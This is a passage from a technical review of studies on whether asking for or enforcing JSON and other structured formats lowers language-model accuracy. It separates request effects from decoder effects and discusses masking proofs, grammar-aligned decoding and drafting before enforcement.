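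The missing schema can explain the model's 7.6% in JSON mode, but not the 28.0% it scored when the prompt did ask for JSON and show the fields. That score is still far below its 70.1% in freeform text. Kurt's broader objection, that the freeform and JSON prompts were worded differently, applies to both results. The gap between the freeform and JSON scores could come from the wording as easily as from the format.

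To separate the two, Kurt reran Last Letter on the same model with two prompts, each with and without enforcement. One prompt asked for reasoning in ordinary text followed by "The final answer is". The other asked for a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Both included a worked example, so the test was not zero-shot. Enforcement made the model's output match the pattern that a parser would search for, with up to 250 characters of reasoning and then exactly four letters. The table gives the share of correct answers.

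| Prompt | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| JSON | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Enforcement added three or four points under either prompt, and switching from the text prompt to the JSON prompt added eight or nine. A tester who compared enforced text (0.68) with unenforced JSON (0.73) would conclude that enforcement lowers the score by five points, when the prompt caused the whole difference.

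Kurt found that enforcement raised scores on all three reasoning tasks that Tam and colleagues had used: from 0.77 to 0.78 on GSM8K, from 0.73 to 0.77 on Last Letter, and from 0.41 to 0.44 on Shuffled Objects, which involves tracking objects through a series of swaps. Kurt concludes that structured generation clearly doesn't hurt performance. However, the gains are small and come from a single 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Last Letter has 150 questions, so its four-point gain is six answers, which could easily be chance.

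On GSM8K and Last Letter, Kurt's prompts asked for JSON in both conditions, so the "unstructured" scores aren't freeform scores either. The reruns therefore measure the effect of enforcing JSON when the prompt already asks for it, not how much scores drop when JSON replaces ordinary text. Only the table above makes that comparison, and there the JSON prompt scored higher than the text prompt.

### Two retests

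Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran .txt's code but changed the unstructured prompts to ask for plain-text reasoning and an answer after the word "ANSWER" instead of JSON. With three worked examples, Llama 3 8B scored 80.0% in freeform text and 79.5% in enforced JSON on GSM8K, 74.0% and 78.0% on Last Letter, and 42.7% and 43.9% on Shuffled Objects. Kurt's conclusion held for that model even against true freeform text.

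It didn't hold as well for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the accuracy Castillo measured, in per cent, with JSON produced through a tool call, in JSON mode, and with OpenAI's software enforcing a full schema.

| Task | Worked examples | Freeform | Tool call | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Last Letter | 0 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
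| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 95.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 3 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

On the first two tasks the format made little difference. On Shuffled Objects, JSON lost between 5 and 15 points without examples and at least 23 points with three. Castillo couldn't close the gap by adjusting the prompts. With the wording of Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.9% in freeform text and 81.8% under an enforced schema. Castillo's zero-shot prompts raised both scores but raised the freeform score more, and the gap grew from one point to five, so poor prompts can hide a loss from the format as well as create one.

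Castillo's comparison also has flaws. The freeform parser was slightly more lenient, since it removed commas and full stops at the end of an answer. Castillo justifies this by arguing that a schema tells the model more about the expected answer than a text prompt does. Answers that failed to parse got up to three retries, which mainly helped the tool calls. Neither choice seems enough to explain a 15-point loss.

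The results on Shuffled Objects are still compatible with the narrower claim that enforcement does no harm. Without examples, the enforced schema did better than JSON mode and tool calls, which also returned JSON. The remaining five-point gap came from moving from text to JSON, which also required changing the prompt.

In the third part of JSONSchemaBench, Geng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of enforcement alone. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same three tasks, both alone and under each of the four open-source engines. The prompts, based on Kurt's, included worked examples and asked for an object with a reasoning field and an answer field. The model alone scored 50.7% on Last Letter, 52.6% on Shuffled Objects and 80.1% on GSM8K. No engine lowered any of these scores. Guidance raised each by more than three points, to 54.0%, 55.9% and 83.8%. The other three engines gained between 1.5 and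 3.6 points on GSM8K, between 0.5 and 2.6 on Last Letter, and less than half a point on Shuffled Objects, where Llamacpp gained nothing.

All four engines enforced the same simple object, yet their scores differed by up to three points, about as much as the best of them improved on the model alone. Geng and colleagues suggest that Guidance did best because of token healing, which backs up and lets the model choose a token again when the prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. If they are right, part of the gain came from better handling of tokens rather than from enforcement itself. As with Kurt's reruns, the developers of the winning software have ties to the test.

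### Why masking should not lower accuracy

A simple argument predicts these small, mostly positive effects. Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. Their proof uses the masking notation introduced earlier, where Z_t is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens at step t.

1. Fix the prompt and the reasoning that the model has already written. Suppose exactly one string counts as a correct answer, and call it Y*. It consists of T tokens.
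2. Without a constraint, the model's expected accuracy is the probability that it writes Y*. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.
3. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z_t. If the constraint allows Y*, its probability under masking is

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad Z^* = Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T$$

4. Each Z_t is a share of the total probability, so it is at most 1, and so is their product Z*. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make P(Y*) smaller.
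5. If the mask removes any token with a probability above zero along the way to Y*, then Z* is less than 1 and accuracy rises.

For the price field in the museum object, the model in the earlier invented example gave probability 0.5 to the token 12, 0.4 to a quotation mark and 0.1 to the token 15. If after 12 it closes the object with probability 0.9 and writes "euros" with probability 0.1, then without a constraint it writes the price correctly and closes the object with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The schema rules out the quotation mark and the word "euros", so Z_1 is 0.6, Z_2 is 0.9, and Z* is 0.54. Masking raises this probability to 0.45/0.54, or about 0.83.

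The result also holds at temperature 0. If each token of the correct answer was already the most likely, it stays the most likely when some competing tokens are removed.

The argument also holds when more than one output is correct. Masking can't lower the probability of any output it allows, so it can't lower accuracy as long as it allows every output that the parser would mark correct. This condition holds for a JSON object with a reasoning field that accepts any text. It fails if the schema limits the length of the reasoning, as Kurt's did at 250 characters, because some correct answers may need more reasoning than the limit allows.

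The experiments agree with the proof. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on GSM8K, Last Letter and the eight-name version of Last Letter, for every model and method that Nguyen and colleagues compared. The proof nearly guarantees this result when the parser accepts only the expected format, so the size of the gains is more informative than their direction.

### Where the proof stops

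Suppose the correct answer to a problem is one half. A model writes "1/2" with probability 0.5, "0.5" with probability 0.3 and "0.7" with probability 0.2. A strict parser reads only decimals, while a lenient one also reads fractions. A constraint that allows only decimals removes "1/2" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Decimals-only parser | Lenient parser | Probability under the constraint |
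|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | wrong | right | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | right | right | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | wrong | wrong | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The constraint doubles the score compared with the decimals-only parser, as the proof says it must. But it loses 20 points to the lenient parser, because it doesn't convert "1/2" into "0.5". It discards the fraction and shares out its probability between the right decimal and the wrong one. All of this model's fractions are right, while only 60% of its decimals are. In a one-step choice like this, a constraint beats a lenient parser only when the model's answers in the allowed form are more accurate than its answers in the forbidden forms. (At temperature 0 the two would tie. The model would write "1/2" without the constraint and "0.5" with it.)

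Geng and colleagues describe a similar case with tokens. When the correct answer is 89000 and a model would have written "89,000", a constraint that blocks the comma may lead it to continue in an unusual way and write "890000". A parser that strips commas would have marked the original answer correct.

Nguyen and colleagues use a parser that rejects JSON inside a code block. They concede that this may seem harsh, but they point out that a tester who accepts code blocks should also write a schema that allows them. Otherwise the constraint rules out answers the tester would have counted as right, and the guarantee no longer applies.

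Much of the evidence that format requirements lower accuracy comes from lenient scoring. Schall and de Melo, for instance, marked an answer correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it. *The Format Tax* also scored leniently and found that, with the prompt held fixed, enforcement lowered accuracy on open models by an average of 1.6 points. This doesn't contradict the proof, which uses a different rule for what counts as correct.

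A further experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tests a constraint that forbids the expected answer. They asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews with exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". Enforcing those two labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because the models were already writing them. They then blocked both labels and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Favorable" or "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a promising sign for content filters, since the models mostly kept the right sentiment. The drop also shows how much a constraint can lower accuracy when it contradicts the prompt.

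The guarantee is sound, but its proof compares masking only with a single unconstrained attempt, and retrying can work better. In the earlier example from *Attention Meets Reachability*, the model begins 40% of attempts with an opening that it always finishes validly, and the rest with one that usually leads to invalid output. Suppose the correct answer always follows the first opening. One unconstrained attempt and one masked attempt are then each right 40% of the time, but a developer who retries without masking until the output is valid gets the right answer 87% of the time.

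A fair comparison also has to keep the reasoning fixed. A constraint that applies from the first token can change how the model works through a problem, and so can a prompt that asks for JSON. Nguyen and colleagues consider constraints on the reasoning separately. A constraint that rules out all good reasoning always hurts, and one that allows only good reasoning always helps. A realistic constraint removes some of both good and bad reasoning, so its effect can't be predicted in general.

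*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* examines the case where Z_t is small, meaning that the model gives little probability to any allowed token. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the correct string then has its largest relative gain. But a small Z_t also means that the model was about to write something else, and the mask forces it onto a path it would rarely have taken. The paper proposes the unconstrained draft described earlier, which makes the allowed tokens likely before the constraint applies. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, adding the draft raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 73.9%. Both methods compared guarantee valid output, so the gain came from the draft.

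### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three kinds and measure what each adds. A format constraint enforces only the structure and lets the answer be any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as a negative number on GSM8K, a number outside 0 to 999 on the AIME competition problems, or a Last Letter answer that isn't exactly four letters long. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step", which had mixed results.

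They tested ten open models on Last Letter with no worked examples. In one method the model wrote both its reasoning and its answer inside a JSON object, and in the other it reasoned in ordinary text and wrote only the final answer in JSON. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the models with no constraint, with a format constraint, and with a validity constraint added.

| Model | Everything in JSON | Free reasoning, JSON answer |
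|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 → 1.8 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 → 35.8 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 42.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 8.4 → 9.8 | 54.2 → 55.0 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 → 75.6 → 79.6 | 72.0 → 72.0 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 → 86.7 → 88.9 | 87.6 → 87.6 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 → 92.7 → 93.3 | 93.9 → 94.7 → 95.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2 → 0.2 → 0.2 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 63.4 |

The format constraint helped most when a model had been ignoring the requested format. Qwen3.5-9B gained more than 60 points from it with everything in JSON. When the models reasoned freely, they already wrote readable answers, and the format constraint added an average of only 1.6 points across the ten models. Most of that came from Qwen3.5-2B. The validity constraint then added 8.3 points on average, and Llama3-8B gained the most, at 17.4 points.

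Many of the gains in validity come from correcting copying errors. One model worked out that the names in "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" end in o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". When the answer had to be four letters, it wrote "oyaa". In other cases a model put spaces between the letters. A more lenient parser would also have fixed those answers, but it could not restore a missing letter without going back to the reasoning.

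These gains shrink as models improve. The four-letter rule added only one point to Qwen3.5-27B's score. On the harder eight-name version, though, an eight-letter rule added 3.9 points, so a strong model can still benefit when a task is hard enough that it makes mistakes.

The left-hand column fits less well with the idea that fair comparisons remove the loss. Even with the format enforced, Llama3-8B got 2.0% with everything in JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, and Kurt's rerun supports them. A Llama 3 model of the same size scored 77% in that rerun, on the same task, with a reasoning field and an enforced four-letter answer. The most obvious difference is that Kurt's prompt included a worked example that spelled out the last letter of each name. The two tests also differed in wording and other settings, so the example may not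 explain all 75 points. But a developer who sent the zero-shot JSON prompt to this model would have got almost nothing right, and enforcing the format would not have helped.

Constraints sometimes improve scores when the prompts are identical. *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper from the same group, attributes these gains largely to the model writing more tokens, which gives it more room to reason. The newer token counts don't support this explanation for JSON. On GSM8K, the constraint raised Qwen3-4B's score from 85.3% to 88.3%, although the model wrote about 135 tokens in both cases.

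### Constraints that give the model information

A validity constraint contains facts about the answer, such as its length, so a comparison with an unconstrained model is unequal unless both models get those facts. Kurt's pattern required exactly four capital letters, so Kurt's gain on Last Letter combines the effect of the format with the effect of that rule. Geng and colleagues limited answers on Shuffled Objects to the letters A to E, which affects the score even when the model doesn't know the answer. An unconstrained model that names no option scores zero, but a constrained model has to name one, and a guess is right about a fifth of the time. If 10% of the unconstrained answers named no option, forced guesses alone would add about two percentage points.

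Such constraints are still useful to developers. The museum's schema lists the seven days of the week, which helps a calendar program. But they cause a problem when a tester uses the result to compare formats or models. The tester can give the unconstrained model the same facts in its prompt, for instance that the answer has four letters, or report the two gains separately, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Their split suggests that when models can reason freely, most of the benefit credited to constrained decoding comes from the facts in the constraint.

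### Matched requests without enforcement

Asking for a format may lower accuracy by itself, apart from any effect of enforcing it. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o for its reasoning and final answer in ordinary text, JSON, XML and YAML, describing the two parts in almost the same words each time. No software enforced the format, and all the main tests were zero-shot.

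The team also varied the instruction, telling GPT-4o to approach the problem in a standard role, such as a maths teacher, or as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. The eight datasets covered maths, last letters, shuffled objects, credit decisions, network faults and code that may or may not compile. For each dataset and format, the researchers counted the questions that GPT-4o got right in one format and wrong in the other, tested whether the imbalance was larger than chance would produce, and combined the results over the five roles. A separate test did the same for the effect of the role. Based on which tests were significant, they classified each case as an effect of the format, the instruction, both or neither.

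Yuan and colleagues tested 24 combinations of dataset and format, each at two significance levels, and report no effect of format in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. Format had a significant effect in two combinations at the stricter 5% level and in three at the 10% level. If format never mattered, chance alone would produce about one and about two such results, so even these effects may not be real. The effects also differ in direction. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered it on the code task from 83.1% to 79.1%, but YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

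Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. On the network-fault dataset, which had only 40 questions, JSON raised accuracy from 25.0% to 33.0%, and this still counted as no effect. GPT-4o scored 94% or more in ordinary text on three of the other datasets, which leaves little room to see a gain and suggests that the problems were too easy to challenge the model. Fan found losses mainly on harder problems and with long schemas, whereas the schema here had two fields.

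The weaker models did worse. Four smaller open models showed an effect of the format or the instruction in 7 of 24 scenarios, and on some tasks fewer than half of their answers were in the requested format, while GPT-4o's always were. GPT-4.1 behaved much like GPT-4o, including a weakness on Shuffled Objects, where Castillo had found GPT-4o-mini's largest loss. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in hidden text before it answers, was consistently little affected by changes of format. The leading models of late 2026 also reason before answering, so o3 is probably the best guide to how they would handle a short schema.

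## Whether the loss enters at the prompt or at the decoder

A format requirement can affect a model in two places. Asking for JSON in the prompt changes the kind of text the model is likely to write, and the decoder may then block every token that would break the format. A better decoding engine can't fix a loss caused by the prompt, but a developer can avoid one caused by the decoder by dropping the constraint and asking again whenever an output is invalid.

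To separate the prompt's effect from the decoder's, a study needs three runs on the same questions: one in freeform text, one that requests JSON, and one that requests JSON and also enforces it during decoding.

request effect = freeform accuracy − accuracy when JSON is requested

decoder effect = accuracy when JSON is requested − accuracy when JSON is also enforced

*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 book by Luv Verma, reports three scores for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 GSM8K problems: 83.9% in freeform text, 80.5% with JSON requested and 55.2% with JSON enforced. Accuracy fell 3.4 points when the prompt requested JSON (the request effect) and another 25.3 points when the decoder enforced it (the decoder effect), for a total loss of 28.7 points.

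The two effects can also have opposite signs. In the same test, Qwen3-8B scored 90.9% in freeform text, 95.1% when asked for JSON, and 93.9% with JSON enforced. Its request effect was therefore −4.2 points and its decoder effect 1.2 points, where a positive effect is a loss. Its score in enforced JSON was still three points higher than in freeform text.

### Evidence that the request costs more

*The Format Tax* reports the largest experiment built to separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and 500 writing assignments. Each model answered in freeform text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, the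 structured answers had a reasoning part followed by an answer part.

The freeform prompt contained only the task. Three other prompts added a formal description of the format, two worked examples, or both, and the researchers ran each of these with and without a mask that enforced the format. They didn't use the mask with the freeform prompt, because a model that hasn't been told the format produces incoherent text when forced to write in it.

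All six open models lost accuracy on average. The table shows the averages over the three reasoning tasks, four formats and three prompts, with hidden reasoning turned off. Freeform accuracy is in per cent and the effects are in points.

| Model | Freeform accuracy | Request effect | Decoder effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
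| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | −0.6 |
| Mean | 61.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

Lee and colleagues report a request effect of 3.9 points because they count only the prompt with both the description and the examples. By either figure, the request accounts for about 70% of the loss.

They also tested 144 combinations of model, task and format, with and without enforcement, for statistical significance. Structure significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of them and raised it in 4. Chance would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains, so it could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Forty of the losses were on competition maths, 26 on the puzzles and only 6 on the science questions, where there are few questions and a loss is harder to detect.

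Of 72 combinations, each counted once, 39 showed a significant effect. The effect appeared with the request alone in 24 of these, with both the request and the enforcement in 12, and only with enforcement in 3.

Better prompts did not remove the loss. With JSON requested but not enforced, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 7.8 points across the three tasks when the prompt described the format, 7.4 when it gave examples and 9.8 when it did both. Examples did prevent a much larger loss on the puzzles in LaTeX, where the same model lost 31.3 points with only the description and 9.5 with only the examples.

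### Shorter answers, and answering before formatting

Lee and colleagues trace much of the loss to length. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the freeform ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong least often when the two answers were about equally long, and over 40% of the time when the structured answer was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without enforcement, which suggests that the request for structure changed how the models worked through the problem.

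Some of that switching is unrelated to format. The researchers sampled one answer per question at temperature 1, so two freeform runs would also disagree on some questions. The difference in average accuracy is better evidence of format's effect than the number of switched answers.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions with many acceptable answers, asking for structure without any masking also changed which answer the models chose. The result does not measure accuracy, but it shows that the request has an effect in far more models than the accuracy studies have covered.

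If the format request shortens or redirects the reasoning, letting the model finish reasoning first should help. In the two-turn method, the model answers freely and is then asked to put its answer into the format. This significantly raised accuracy over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 combinations, by an average of 6.8 points, and significantly lowered it in 2. Turning on hidden reasoning helped in 43 combinations, by 9.2 points, but hurt in 11.

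The two-turn method sometimes scored higher than the freeform answers it started from, by about 7 points for Qwen3-8B on the science questions. Reformatting alone can't correct a wrong answer, so the model probably made a second attempt when it saw the question again. It may also have given a final answer where its first response had not. In either case, the two-turn gain overstates how much of the loss came from formatting.

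The writing test gave a similar result. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated Qwen3-8B's freeform writing at 51.5% and its LaTeX writing 13.7 points lower. With the markup stripped out before judging, the LaTeX writing still scored 10.1 points below freeform, so most of the drop was in the prose itself. The two-turn method cut that gap to 2.5 points. Hidden reasoning did not close it, perhaps because a scratchpad helps less with prose than with calculation.

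### Commercial models

Three of the four commercial models were more accurate on average when the prompt asked for a format. Averaged over the reasoning tasks and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5 each. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four according to Lee and colleagues, lost 5.2 points.

Much of the gain came from the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano's score rose by 13.5 points when JSON was requested. For each of two models, the researchers read 100 of the answers that the model had got right only in a structured format, and found that most of the freeform failures were real reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the models work through the clues more reliably.

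Enforcing a format can still lower these models' scores. GPT-5.4 nano lost only 2.7 points on competition maths when XML was requested, but 59.4 when an XML grammar was enforced. Under the grammar, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field and did no calculation. Enforced JSON did not have this effect, and the older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML grammar well. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

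The finding that newer commercial models avoid the loss holds for requested formats and for enforced JSON with simple schemas. It is based on only three models, all small or fast versions sold as cheaper options. Fan's tests also used no enforcement, and their long schema lowered Haiku 4.5's score on competition maths by 36 points, mostly because of a low token limit.

### Evidence that enforcement costs more

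Verma reaches the opposite conclusion in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The test used three open models on GSM8K, with five runs each and hidden reasoning turned off.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform accuracy (%) | 83.9 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| JSON requested (%) | 80.5 | 79.5 | 95.1 |
| JSON enforced (%) | 55.2 | 75.1 | 93.9 |
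| Request effect (points) | 3.4 | −5.7 | −4.2 |
| Decoder effect (points) | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Verma warns that the enforced score for gpt-oss-20b is noisy. Without that score, the claim depends mostly on one model from 2024. For the other two models, enforced JSON beat freeform text.

In the first version of this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in freeform text, when it normally scores about 92%. Its hidden reasoning was still on, and the token limit cut off the responses before they reached an answer. Any of the three runs can fail this way, and the failure will look like an effect of the request or the decoder.

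*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, by Reddy and colleagues, reports a broader test with the same outcome. Six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters attempted 500 competition maths problems with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described a JSON object containing a list of steps followed by an answer, and with the JSON prompt plus enforcement of the format. The table gives accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points.

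| Model | Plain prompt | Requested | Enforced | Request effect | Decoder effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 3.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 5.2 | 23.2 |

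The mean request effect is 3.1 points, close to what Lee and colleagues found, but the mean decoder effect is 19.7 points, about twelve times theirs.

Very small models can lose a lot of accuracy when software enforces the output format, even on a simple tool call. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of its calls were correct. When the software enforced the same JSON structure, 48.0% were. Every output was valid in both runs, so parsing can't explain the difference. Nearly all the errors were in the duration field. For a 30-minute meeting, the model wrote 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

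Enforcement does not always lower accuracy on tool calls. When Verma tested it on the Berkeley benchmark's simple function calls, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 55.5%, although the same model had lost 25 points on GSM8K. Its calls were already valid without enforcement, so the mask had little to change. The decoder's effect therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

### How masking one token at a time distorts an answer

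Suppose the museum's notice leaves out the price and the calendar program offers two tools. add_event requires a number for the price, while ask_staff takes a question in ordinary words. The model starts with add_event with probability 0.9 and with ask_staff with probability 0.1. After starting with add_event, it would usually write "unknown" as the price, which the schema forbids, and would write a number only 10% of the time. After starting with ask_staff, it always finishes the call validly.

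1. Without a mask, the model writes a valid add_event call with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and a valid ask_staff call with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.
2. Valid calls make up 0.19 of everything it writes, and add_event accounts for 0.09/0.19 of them, or about 47%.
3. With a mask, both tool names are allowed at the start, so the mask changes nothing there and the model picks add_event 90% of the time.
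4. When it reaches the price, the mask removes "unknown" and the model has to write a number that the notice doesn't contain.

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. By the time it blocks "unknown", the model has already chosen the tool. Masking raises the probability of a valid add_event call from 0.09 to 0.9 and leaves ask_staff at 0.10. No valid output becomes less likely, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' proof, but only valid calls to the wrong tool become more likely.

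*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purer example. A grammar allows 17 five-digit strings: 00000, and 1 followed by any four zeros and ones. A model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position gives all 17 strings the same probability, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0. As a result, 00000 appears half the time, more than eight times as often as it should.

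### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to correct this distortion. Its target is the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ is valid}]}$$

To reach this target one token at a time, the software has to know how likely each partial output is to end validly. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, this quantity is called expected future grammaticality. If c(h) is its value for the text h written so far, the corrected probability of the next token v is

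$$q^*(v) = p_t(v)\,\frac{c(hv)}{c(h)}$$

where hv is the text with v added. In the museum example, c is 0.19 at the start, 0.1 after add_event and 1 after ask_staff. The corrected probability of add_event is 0.9 × 0.1/0.19, or 47%, as it should be.

Nobody knows c in advance, and computing it would mean adding up all possible endings. Rejection sampling avoids the problem by drawing whole outputs and discarding the invalid ones. It gives exactly the right distribution, but the museum example would take about five attempts per valid call, and a model that rarely follows a grammar could take thousands.

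Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, also draws whole outputs, but it records each invalid one and removes its probability from later draws. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this amounts to sampling without replacement. ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many, it has to draw each error before it can exclude it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

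*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with two alternatives. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and repeatedly resamples them, which suits graphics processors but needs more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete output and repeatedly rewrites its ending. All three methods converge on the right distribution if they run long enough.

Lee and colleagues argue that the aligned methods cannot recover much accuracy, since the decoder accounts for only 1.6 points of the loss in their tests, though they did not run those methods. Their argument is reasonable for their models and schemas, but it would not apply to Llama-3.1-8B in Verma's test or to the models in Reddy and colleagues' table.

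### Drafting before enforcing

Reddy and colleagues use an approach that takes less compute: they have the model write an unconstrained draft before enforcing the format. Once the draft is in the context, an opening brace is no longer an unlikely next token, so enforcement distorts the model's distribution less at that step. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z_t), where Z_t is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens. The distortion is zero if the mask removes nothing, and 4.6 if the model gives the allowed tokens only 1% of its probability. They call the expected total over the whole output the "projection tax".

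On competition maths, drafting raised the enforced score of Qwen2.5-14B from 47.6% to 58.6%, while the draft itself scored 76.0%. Some of the gain could come from the extra tokens, so the two methods were also compared with the same total token budget. Drafting still scored higher, but by less. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2% with it and 28.6% without.

The evidence that the projection tax causes the errors is weaker. Reddy and colleagues report a correlation across drafts of 0.71 between the share of probability on allowed tokens and correctness. They also say that the models whose share rose most gained the most accuracy, but their own figures don't show this. Drafting raised the 1-billion-parameter model's share most, from 0.46 to 0.82, but its accuracy by only 6 points. The 3-billion-parameter model's share rose least, from 0.70 to 0.74, and its accuracy rose 11 points.

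One of their examples suggests a different cause. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 with an object that had only an answer field, a model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. The model seems to have had no room to finish the calculation, which would also happen without a mask if the prompt asked for that object and the model complied.

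Reddy and colleagues also tested a tighter schema on GSM8K that required the answer to be a whole number instead of any text. The enforced score of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 3.4 points. They report that Qwen2.5-3B's score fell by 18.6 points, from 81.58% to 63.00%, but their main results list 81.58% as the 7B model's score and 73.24% as the 3B model's. If the main results are right, the 3B model's score fell by about 10 points.

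### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the designs side by side, with effects in points.

| Study | Open models | Task | Fields in the object | Request effect | Decoder effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Format Tax*, all formats | six, 3–32 billion parameters | maths, science, puzzles | reasoning, answer | mean 4.2 | mean 1.6 |
| *The Format Tax*, JSON only | the same six | competition maths | reasoning, answer | mean 6.6 | mean 4.3 |
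| *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* | six, 1–14 billion | competition maths | steps, answer | 0.2 to 5.2 | 9.4 to 27.6 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | three, 8–20 billion | grade-school maths | not printed | −5.7 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 25.3 |

The studies roughly agree on the request effect and differ mainly on the decoder effect. Some of that difference comes from averaging, because Lee and colleagues' average decoder effect of 1.6 points includes formats and tasks on which enforcement did little. For JSON on competition maths, the closest match to Reddy and colleagues' test, Lee and colleagues found a decoder effect of 4.3 points, and SmolLM3 3B lost 10.9 points.

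Scoring probably explains more. Reddy and colleagues' table counts a requested-JSON answer as right even if the JSON is broken. Their main results cover what appears to be the same kind of run, but there an answer must be both right and valid. Under that rule, Qwen2.5-14B scored 47.0% with JSON requested and 47.6% with JSON enforced, so its 23-point loss disappears. Across the six models, enforcement changed the strict score by between −0.4 and +3.4 points. Ray's main test on models with under 2 billion parameters has the same pattern. Enforcement lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the share that were both right and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

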